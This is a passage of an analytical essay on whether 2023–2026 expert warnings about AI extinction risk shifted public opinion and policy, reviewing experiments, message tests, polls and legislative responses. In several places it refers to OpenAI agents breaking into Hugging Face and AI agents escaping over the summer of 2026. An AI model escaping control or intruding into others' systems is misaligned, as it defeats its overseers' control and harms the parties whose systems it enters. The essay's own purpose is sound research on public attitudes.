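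The only clear result in the table is a rise in concern about immediate harms. The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, and its P-value of 0.051 is no reason to dismiss it. But in June, with a larger sample, the same rating rose slightly. The unadjusted P-value for that result implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42. The average of the two results is still a small fall. Hoes's statement in the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

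Whatever they had read, participants in June thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Since extinction would have a much larger impact, this suggests that some people weren't picturing it when they answered.

The experiments also let participants express strong concern about every danger without choosing between them. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a voter who calls a politician's office will probably mention only one. Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing months of coverage.

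An experiment on another subject also suggests that one worry about AI can add to others instead of displacing them. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a favourable text about AI's effect on the environment, an unfavourable one or neither. Those who read the unfavourable text, which discussed AI's energy use, also became gloomier about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

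### Two versions of the distraction argument

What Hoes and Gilardi tested is an argument about individual minds:

1. Existential warnings make readers more worried about extinction.
2. Readers have a limited amount of worry to spend on AI.
3. So they worry less about bias, fraud and job losses.

The experiments support the first premise and count against the second.

The other version concerns money, public debate and politicians' time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles and interviews. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

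- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing that the industry should regulate itself.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on what AI might do later.

The second premise is that a discussion with these effects distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today, and the conclusion follows. None of the four effects happens in a reader's mind. Officials could spend the year on superintelligence while voters cared as much as ever about biased software, and a survey of voters would not show where the officials' attention had gone.

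Swoboda and colleagues think the first premise is mostly unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives in other industries have long been prominent in policy debates, where they usually played down the risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also point to steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and to continued funding for organisations that work on it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check most of these facts.

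A critic can accept all of them and still argue that growth doesn't rule out a loss. Suppose a foundation raises its yearly spending on immediate harms from $10 million to $14 million, but would have raised it to $18 million if it hadn't also started a programme on extinction. The new programme has then cost work on immediate harms $4 million a year. To test the institutional version, researchers would need to know what funders and officials would have done without the warnings, and Swoboda and colleagues have no such comparison.

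The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over a decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Those donors might never have paid for research on biased software, so their money was not necessarily taken from it. Officials' time is a better example for the critics, because a government has to divide it between issues.

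The British government emphasised existential risk at its AI Safety Summit in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, comparing it to climate summits, where governments discuss global warming more than the loss of local habitats. But the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article also raises the question of whose livelihood is at stake when people in rich countries decide which fear comes first, and cites misinformation that had already spread in Kenya as an example of what they may overlook.

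Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias may want companies to spend money cleaning their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may consider that spending useless.

Even if good figures proved that money had moved, people who disagree about the size of the extinction risk would still disagree about whether the shift was a distraction. Moving some attention to that risk is sensible if it is substantial and wasteful if it is negligible.

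### Jobs and children against extinction

Some campaigners who believe in existential risk have concluded that they should talk to the public about something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) makes this case. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to get the public involved in AI risk, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people.

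A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. A message chosen equally often as most and least compelling scores about zero.

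Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, whose scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but their detailed results show it fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

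They give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

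All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although it was about mass death. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions of them remembered bombed cities.

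*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* is an older survey about the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning. Many of those who disagreed with the warning said that other threats were more pressing, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Fear of death could explain these answers, but so could an ordinary judgement that the claim is false.

A more basic limit of the message test is that respondents could only rank messages against each other. The scores therefore don't show whether the existential messages would have moved more people than no message, or whether the messages about jobs would have moved anyone. Each theme also had only three messages. One sentence about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A different set of existential messages might also have scored better.

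Trippenbach and colleagues hope that a campaign about jobs and children would lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help protect against catastrophes. They concede that the campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. Their focus groups gave another reason for caution, because participants cared about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the problem as political.

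Campaigners may not have to choose between the themes. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen, with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophe. Engagious says the story worked with both sexes and both ideologies. However, focus groups are small, and a favourable reaction to a speech doesn't show that listeners would call a senator. The break-in also gave campaigners a real event that connects present trouble with loss of control, which Trippenbach and colleagues did not have in 2025.

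### Newcomers and experts

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and then took questions. Soares and Kestin themselves surveyed the audience before and after the event, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

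About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something as bad, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Most respondents (54) chose the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The answers were grouped into seven bands, so the median rose 20 points by moving from the 40–60% band to the next one. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

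People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so a higher starting point does not explain why the experts' estimates changed little. The experts may have heard the arguments before, or been better able to judge Kestin's objections. But there were only ten of them, all self-described experts, and the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people.

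The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard undergraduates answered the same question in 2024, about 40% agreed. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than people who don't. Half of those who came are also missing from the results, and the least persuaded may have been the most likely to leave early or skip the second survey.

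Kestin and Soares also had no control group. They could have surveyed a similar audience before and after a talk on another subject, or invited more people than the room could hold and chosen at random who got in. Without a comparison, they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice or the wish to please a speaker in the room. Anonymous answers reduce the influence of that wish but don't remove it.

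Field, whose survey found that unworried researchers were often unfamiliar with safety concepts, did include a comparison. He had software assign each respondent at random to one of four texts:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of AI with the wrong goals;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning mostly about other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future;
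- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which left out existential risk and served as the baseline.

Respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They liked Russell's excerpt best. One respondent objected that the text they had read extrapolated "naively" from a set of data points.

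Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews that a short text doesn't shift, but his sample was too small to show this. Of his 111 respondents, 87 reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16 ÷ d² people in each, where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. With 22 people per group, that difference is about 0.85, which would be a huge effect for a few minutes' reading. To detect a more realistic 0.2, Field would have needed about 400 people per text. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes a study more sensitive, but probably not sensitive enough here.

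### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Organisers of open letters hope that readers will be impressed by how many experts agree. Climate researchers have spent years studying whether awareness of expert agreement changes public opinion, an idea they call the gateway belief model. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), an experiment in the United States, people who learned how many scientists agreed about global warming raised their estimates of that agreement. They then became more convinced that the climate was changing, that humans were the cause and that it was worrying, which in turn increased their support for public action.

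The first step has held up well elsewhere. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested how 10,527 people responded to the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised readers' estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put the average reader above about 68% of the control group. Beliefs about climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. Worry rose by 0.05, with a margin of error that includes zero, and support for public action did not rise directly. An indirect effect through beliefs is possible but would be tiny. If one standard deviation of extra worry raised support by half a standard deviation, the 0.05 rise in worry would raise support by 0.025.

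The message worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right, so its effect was not limited to people who already agreed with it. However, the participants were volunteers recruited online, and 68% of them had a degree.

This approach is harder to copy for AI, because there is no 97% agreement to report. An accurate message might be that, in 2023, more than a third of surveyed AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A reader could fairly conclude that many of the other researchers gave it a lower chance. So far, consensus messages have worked for promoting AI rather than warning about it, increasing support for its beneficial uses in the two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026).

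Experiments that vary the person who warns about AI are rare. Brodeur and colleagues attributed half of their environmental messages to a scientist and half to a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the unfavourable text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the journalist. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the outcomes they measured, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. But the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so readers in both groups may have attributed the message to scientists. The result doesn't show that people would react the same way to a campaigner and to an employee who had just resigned.

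Zhang (2026) compared more sources in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. Zhang measured fear of AI and how credible people found the post, and published the raw data in June without stating which source participants believed most. Neither experiment tested a company's chief executive and its staff as separate sources, although much of the argument about the warnings of 2026 depends on that difference.

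ControlAI, a campaign group, has paid popular YouTube creators to talk about the dangers of AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the group's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The larger audience is a good reason to hire well-known creators, even if viewers find them no more convincing than anyone else.

### Worry without action

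People can become more worried without doing or supporting anything new. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, written as if by their own child or by a stranger. Both letters made parents feel more for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity. The letter from the parent's own child worked no better than the one from a stranger.

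In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested whether making a distant problem personal changes people's politics. Participants spent several minutes writing a story, with an AI's help, about how the problem would affect their own lives, while others read a professionally written story on the same subject. Among 1,007 people in a study on cuts to science funding, the personal version made the problem feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations but raised policy support by only 0.16. Among 894 people in a study on a cyberattack on satellites, the increases were 0.38 and 0.54. How close a danger feels is therefore a poor guide to how far people's politics will shift, which is a problem for the idea that campaigners mainly need to make AI risk personal. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the larger change for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive,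 so personal stories may raise support for AI policy less if AI becomes a party issue.

Warnings about AI also change beliefs more than they change support for policy. The unfavourable text that Brodeur and colleagues used moved beliefs about AI's environmental impact by 29 points on average, but moved support for stricter regulation of AI companies by only 5 on a scale of the same length. That support was already fairly high, at about 42 in the control group, so some readers may have had little room to increase theirs. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on what people believed. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people what would make them act, but relied on self-reports.

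No one knows how long these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people straight after they had read the headlines, Kestin and Soares repeated their survey before the audience went home, and Field did not contact his experts again. A newcomer who left the Harvard talk 12 points more worried may have kept that estimate for years or dropped it by the next day. A second survey a few months later would have shown whether the change had lasted, but in 2026 it would also have reflected everything else people read about AI that summer.

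## Public opinion and policy after the warnings

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Employees and scientists had spent the summer saying much the same, but most Americans already thought so in January, months before the staff letter, Jacob Coxon's resignation or Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Some measures of opinion hardly moved while those warnings filled the news.

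### Five polls, five questions

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared this result with four others from the same year. Across the five results, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

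| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | – | – |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% | 82% | 59% |
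| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Should US companies stop AI development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 68% | 41% |

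The margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 22. Quinnipiac and CBS News asked about nearly the same thing eight days apart, yet 14% chose the current pace in Quinnipiac's poll and 37% in CBS's. Quinnipiac, unlike CBS, gave people a reason to stop or slow down, which was to evaluate safety, so anyone who preferred the current pace seemed to be turning down a safety check. Quinnipiac also gave a point at which companies could start again.

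With Quinnipiac's wording, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% with CBS's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which fairly describes the responses to the CBS question. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop without giving up on AI permanently.

The other three polls differ in whether the question mentioned "about right" as a possible answer about the pace. The Fox and AP-NORC questions did, and 33% and 27% of respondents, respectively, chose it. The Economist's question named only the two extremes. Respondents could still say that the pace was about right, but only 21% did.

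Some of the spread comes from how pollsters find people. Quinnipiac telephones random numbers, while YouGov questions volunteers who have joined its online panel. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left volunteer panels out of a comparison of five surveys because such panels can produce badly wrong results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked randomly recruited people, 3% did. Without the two YouGov polls, Hendrix's range would be 59% to 77%. Roser's five surveys asked about AI in general, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

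The cleanest evidence on wording comes from asking the same people several versions of a question. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could truthfully report that either a large majority or a small minority of voters wanted a ban. The institute supports regulation and used a volunteer panel, but neither fact explains the 42-point difference, because the same people answered both questions.

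### Concern and priority

In the autumn, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were "very" (38%) or "somewhat" (35%) concerned when asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser took this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk.

That claim goes a little further than the poll answers support. A comment in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, points out that "how concerned are you" is ambiguous. Some people will consider how likely the disaster is, while others may answer based on how terrible it would be. A person who gives extinction one chance in ten thousand could honestly say "very concerned". Quinnipiac's wording is also mild, since many things "could potentially threaten" survival. YouGov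 has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race", and usually finds that well under 50% are concerned.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Even after AI agents had escaped over the summer, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents, the danger that many of the experts stressed.

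Naming a danger in a poll makes respondents think of it. The University College London team suspected that surveys of AI researchers have the same effect. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI ranked fifth by the share of people at least somewhat concerned. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick up to three likely causes; 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change.

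These rankings compare AI with other catastrophes. Politicians would learn more from a comparison with issues such as prices, health care or immigration, but none of the questions above provides one. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents did not have to choose between the two. A voter can be very concerned about AI and still vote based on the cost of rent. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which suggests that many of them did not yet see it as a major one.

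### Parties and countries

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were level, and in June 2026 Democrats were more worried, by 56% to 49%, according to Roser's figures.

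The parties' reversal on confidence in AI was even sharper. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence had hardly changed. Expert warnings can't easily explain this, because voters in both parties could hear them and Republicans became more confident. The change of president in January 2025 fits better, since people often judge a technology partly by which politicians promote it.

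In Hendrix's comparison, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to say in January that AI was moving too fast. In the autumn polls the gap was between 22 and 27 points. President Trump had rejected a slowdown on 13 September, three days before the first of those polls began, and some Republicans may have followed him, but the polls' questions differ too much to prove it. The parties were still close on safeguards, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanting strict regulation.

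Americans are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and jobs than people in most of the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed in 2026, according to its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* described Asia and Latin America as more excited about AI and Europe and North America as more nervous. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. People can feel positive about AI and still expect it to do harm. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality in a separate 37-country survey by Pew.

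The famous scientists who gave warnings were in the news in many countries, so if their warnings explained public worry, one would expect it to vary less between countries. But Americans may have heard more from them.

### Five years of the same questions

The best evidence of change comes from pollsters who repeat a question. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who said yes:

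| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise happened between December 2022, when Pew did that year's survey, and early August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out in those eight months, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. (Pew's wording in 2021 was slightly different, which matters little here because the result barely changed the next year.)

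In two other survey series, concern fell after the letters of 2023 and only later rose again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is closer to the experts' warnings. On 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter became news, YouGov (2023) found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned. By 20 November, after the extinction statement and a British summit on AI safety, the figure was 43%. It was 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov then recorded a rise during 2025.

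In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the escaped agents, the staff letter and Coxon's resignation, the figure was 53%. Given the sample sizes, a true rise of more than about three points is unlikely. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% of Americans in the Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast. In October, 71% of registered voters thought so.

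The warnings of that summer probably had little effect on people's general view of AI. They may have had more effect on the fear that AI could kill everyone, but there is no earlier figure to compare with Quinnipiac's 73%, and a question about daily life would not detect such a change.

### Other reasons to worry

Worry about jobs is the most plausible rival explanation for the pessimism about AI in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup and Pew recorded smaller rises. The change was especially large among young people, whose general view of AI also worsened most. In Pew's series, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. All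 of this happened before the staff letter. But worry about jobs may be a result of the pessimism, since people who come to dislike AI for another reason may then expect the worst from it in every area, including jobs.

Data centres gave people a local reason to object to AI. In an early June poll, YouGov (2026) found that many Americans were uncomfortable with them. The AP's report on its September poll, published in Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. Someone who objects to a data centre near their home may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without thinking about superintelligence.

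Personal use could make people more worried about AI or, through familiarity, less worried. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that about one in four Americans used chatbots daily. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI.

The effect of security incidents on public opinion is the hardest to separate from that of expert warnings, because most people learned of the incidents through the companies' own announcements and experts' comments. If a reader was frightened by the break-in at Hugging Face and then read Coxon's thread, neither the reader nor a pollster could tell which had shaped the reader's opinion.

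Chief executives may not have persuaded many people directly, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust might make people more receptive to an employee who resigns.

### How to find out whether a letter changed minds

Suppose that 50% of people are worried about AI in June and 56% in September, and that scientists publish a letter in July. The letter might have caused the whole rise, or a wave of lay-offs in August might have. The letter might also have raised concern by ten points while good news about medicine lowered it by four. Opposing effects can also cancel out, so the flat polls of 2026 don't prove that the warnings had no effect.

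Organisers know the release date in advance and the public doesn't, so a better design would have them share it with a pollster in confidence. The pollster would draw one random sample, assign each person at random to a day in the week before or after the release, and ask everybody the same questions. Assigning the days matters because people who answer the first email differ from people who answer the fifth. If concern was steady until the release and jumped that day, the letter would be the likely cause. The pollster could also ask about something the letter shouldn't affect, such as data centres' use of water. If those answers jumped too, something other than the letter was affecting responses.

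Political scientists already use surveys that were under way when an unexpected event happened. Jordi Muñoz, Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Enrique Hernández explain in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2020) that this works only if the people interviewed before and after the event are comparable and nothing else important happens at the same time.

September 2026 does not meet the second condition. Coxon's resignation surprised the public, but OpenAI announced its result on fluid motion the same day and had released a new model five days earlier. The staff letter, which came a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, would have been a somewhat better case.

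Such a study would also have to be large. To detect a three-point change in an opinion that about half the public holds, the pollster would need to interview roughly 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,400 people before the release and as many after it. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 in total. Even a study that size would measure opinion only in the days after one letter. It would miss the way a decade of warnings may have slowly made a strange idea familiar.

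YouGov's first poll in April 2023 asked about extinction after a question about the proposed pause, which mentioned fears of profound risks. The pollsters worried that this had influenced people's answers, so they asked again without the pause question. Both times, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A brief reminder of the letter seems to have made little difference, although YouGov also made other changes between the polls.

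### After March 2023: no pause, but hearings and a summit

Governments leave better records of how they respond to warnings than readers do. Officials may name the warning that prompted a speech or bill, but politicians can also cite a letter to support something they had already planned.

No frontier company announced a pause in response to the March 2023 letter. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised it, told The Guardian that September that he hadn't expected one because competition between the companies was too fierce. He said the letter had achieved more than he expected, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the upcoming summit in Britain. Because the letter's main request had failed, Tegmark had reason to say he never expected it to succeed, but signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec the same thing that spring, before the outcome was known.

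The clearest documented response came from twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law. On 17 April, they answered the pause letter with one of their own. They rejected some of the pause letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its core message, and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a world summit on AI.

In Washington, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman on 16 May. Senators raised the moratorium proposed in the letter, and Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. It is doubtful that the letter led to the hearing, since senators would probably have wanted to question the maker of ChatGPT anyway.

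Britain changed course most visibly. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that the government had published a policy paper that day promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". When the extinction statement appeared two months later, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at it very carefully. A week after that he announced the summit, held in November. His remark shows that he had noticed the statement, but only the timing connects it to the summit. He had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a few days before they signed it, and that private conversation may have influenced him more than the 22-word statement did. President Biden's executive order of 30 October is even less clearly connected, since its text mentions neither letter.

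### From July to December 2026

There was more political activity in 2026, and more of it left a trail.

| Date | Response | Link to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in; the staff letter had not appeared |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the staff letter | Documented, but OpenAI had helped with the wording |
| 4 August | Josh Gottheimer calls for mandatory rules | Documented: he named the letter and the escaped agents |
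| Early September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose a pause | Sanders cited insiders' warnings, but after the announcement |
| 13 September | President Trump rejects a slowdown | Documented: he was answering the calls for one |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Timing only |
| November | Amodei's plan for legislation | Documented: the sequel to his September essay |
| After Amodei's plan | David Sacks calls it "regulatory capture" | Documented: a direct reply |

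Work on the AI Kill Switch Act began before the break-in became public, although its sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced the bill. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reports that the posted draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The incident therefore wasn't the reason the two men started writing the bill, though it may have won the bill attention and supporters.

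The pause proposal from Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar followed a similar course. The week before Coxon resigned, they announced a plan to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence. The day after his resignation, Sanders pointed out that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Common Dreams reported that the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey the same day in which 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Few of those surveyed had probably heard of Coxon. His thread gave the two politicians a better argument for a bill that was already public and, according to this poll, already popular.

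The companies' endorsements are an odd kind of consequence, because OpenAI had helped write the request it was supporting and was already talking to the government that the request addressed. The government was also already involved, and Axios dates its new role as the industry's gatekeeper to April, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find long-hidden security flaws in widely used software.

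The statement from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer is the strongest evidence that the letter itself reached Congress, though Gottheimer wanted mandatory rules, which the signatories had not asked for. The letter's phrase "pace the frontier" appears in a September statement on the site of the New York State Assembly (2026), in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to agree on a shared framework for pacing. The phrase is weaker evidence than a citation, but it suggests that someone involved in the statement had read the letter.

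Asked about a slowdown after Amodei's essay, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he allowed that the country could have guardrails. Sixteen days later, he and the companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX were to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These measures concern how companies check their work and do not limit how fast they move. They could be a concession to the people who had raised the alarm, a reaction to the break-ins, or an attempt to prevent stricter laws.

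In November, Amodei went much further in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training runs. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. According to Axios, Sacks, who had dared the companies in September to slow down on their own, responded by alleging regulatory capture. The proposed wait is some evidence against that charge, since it would slow the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own.

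The midterm elections took place in between. The Washington Post, which Hendrix cites, reported in September that Democrats had "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats to do better, while 21% preferred the Republicans and 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

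## Whether the alarm is a panic

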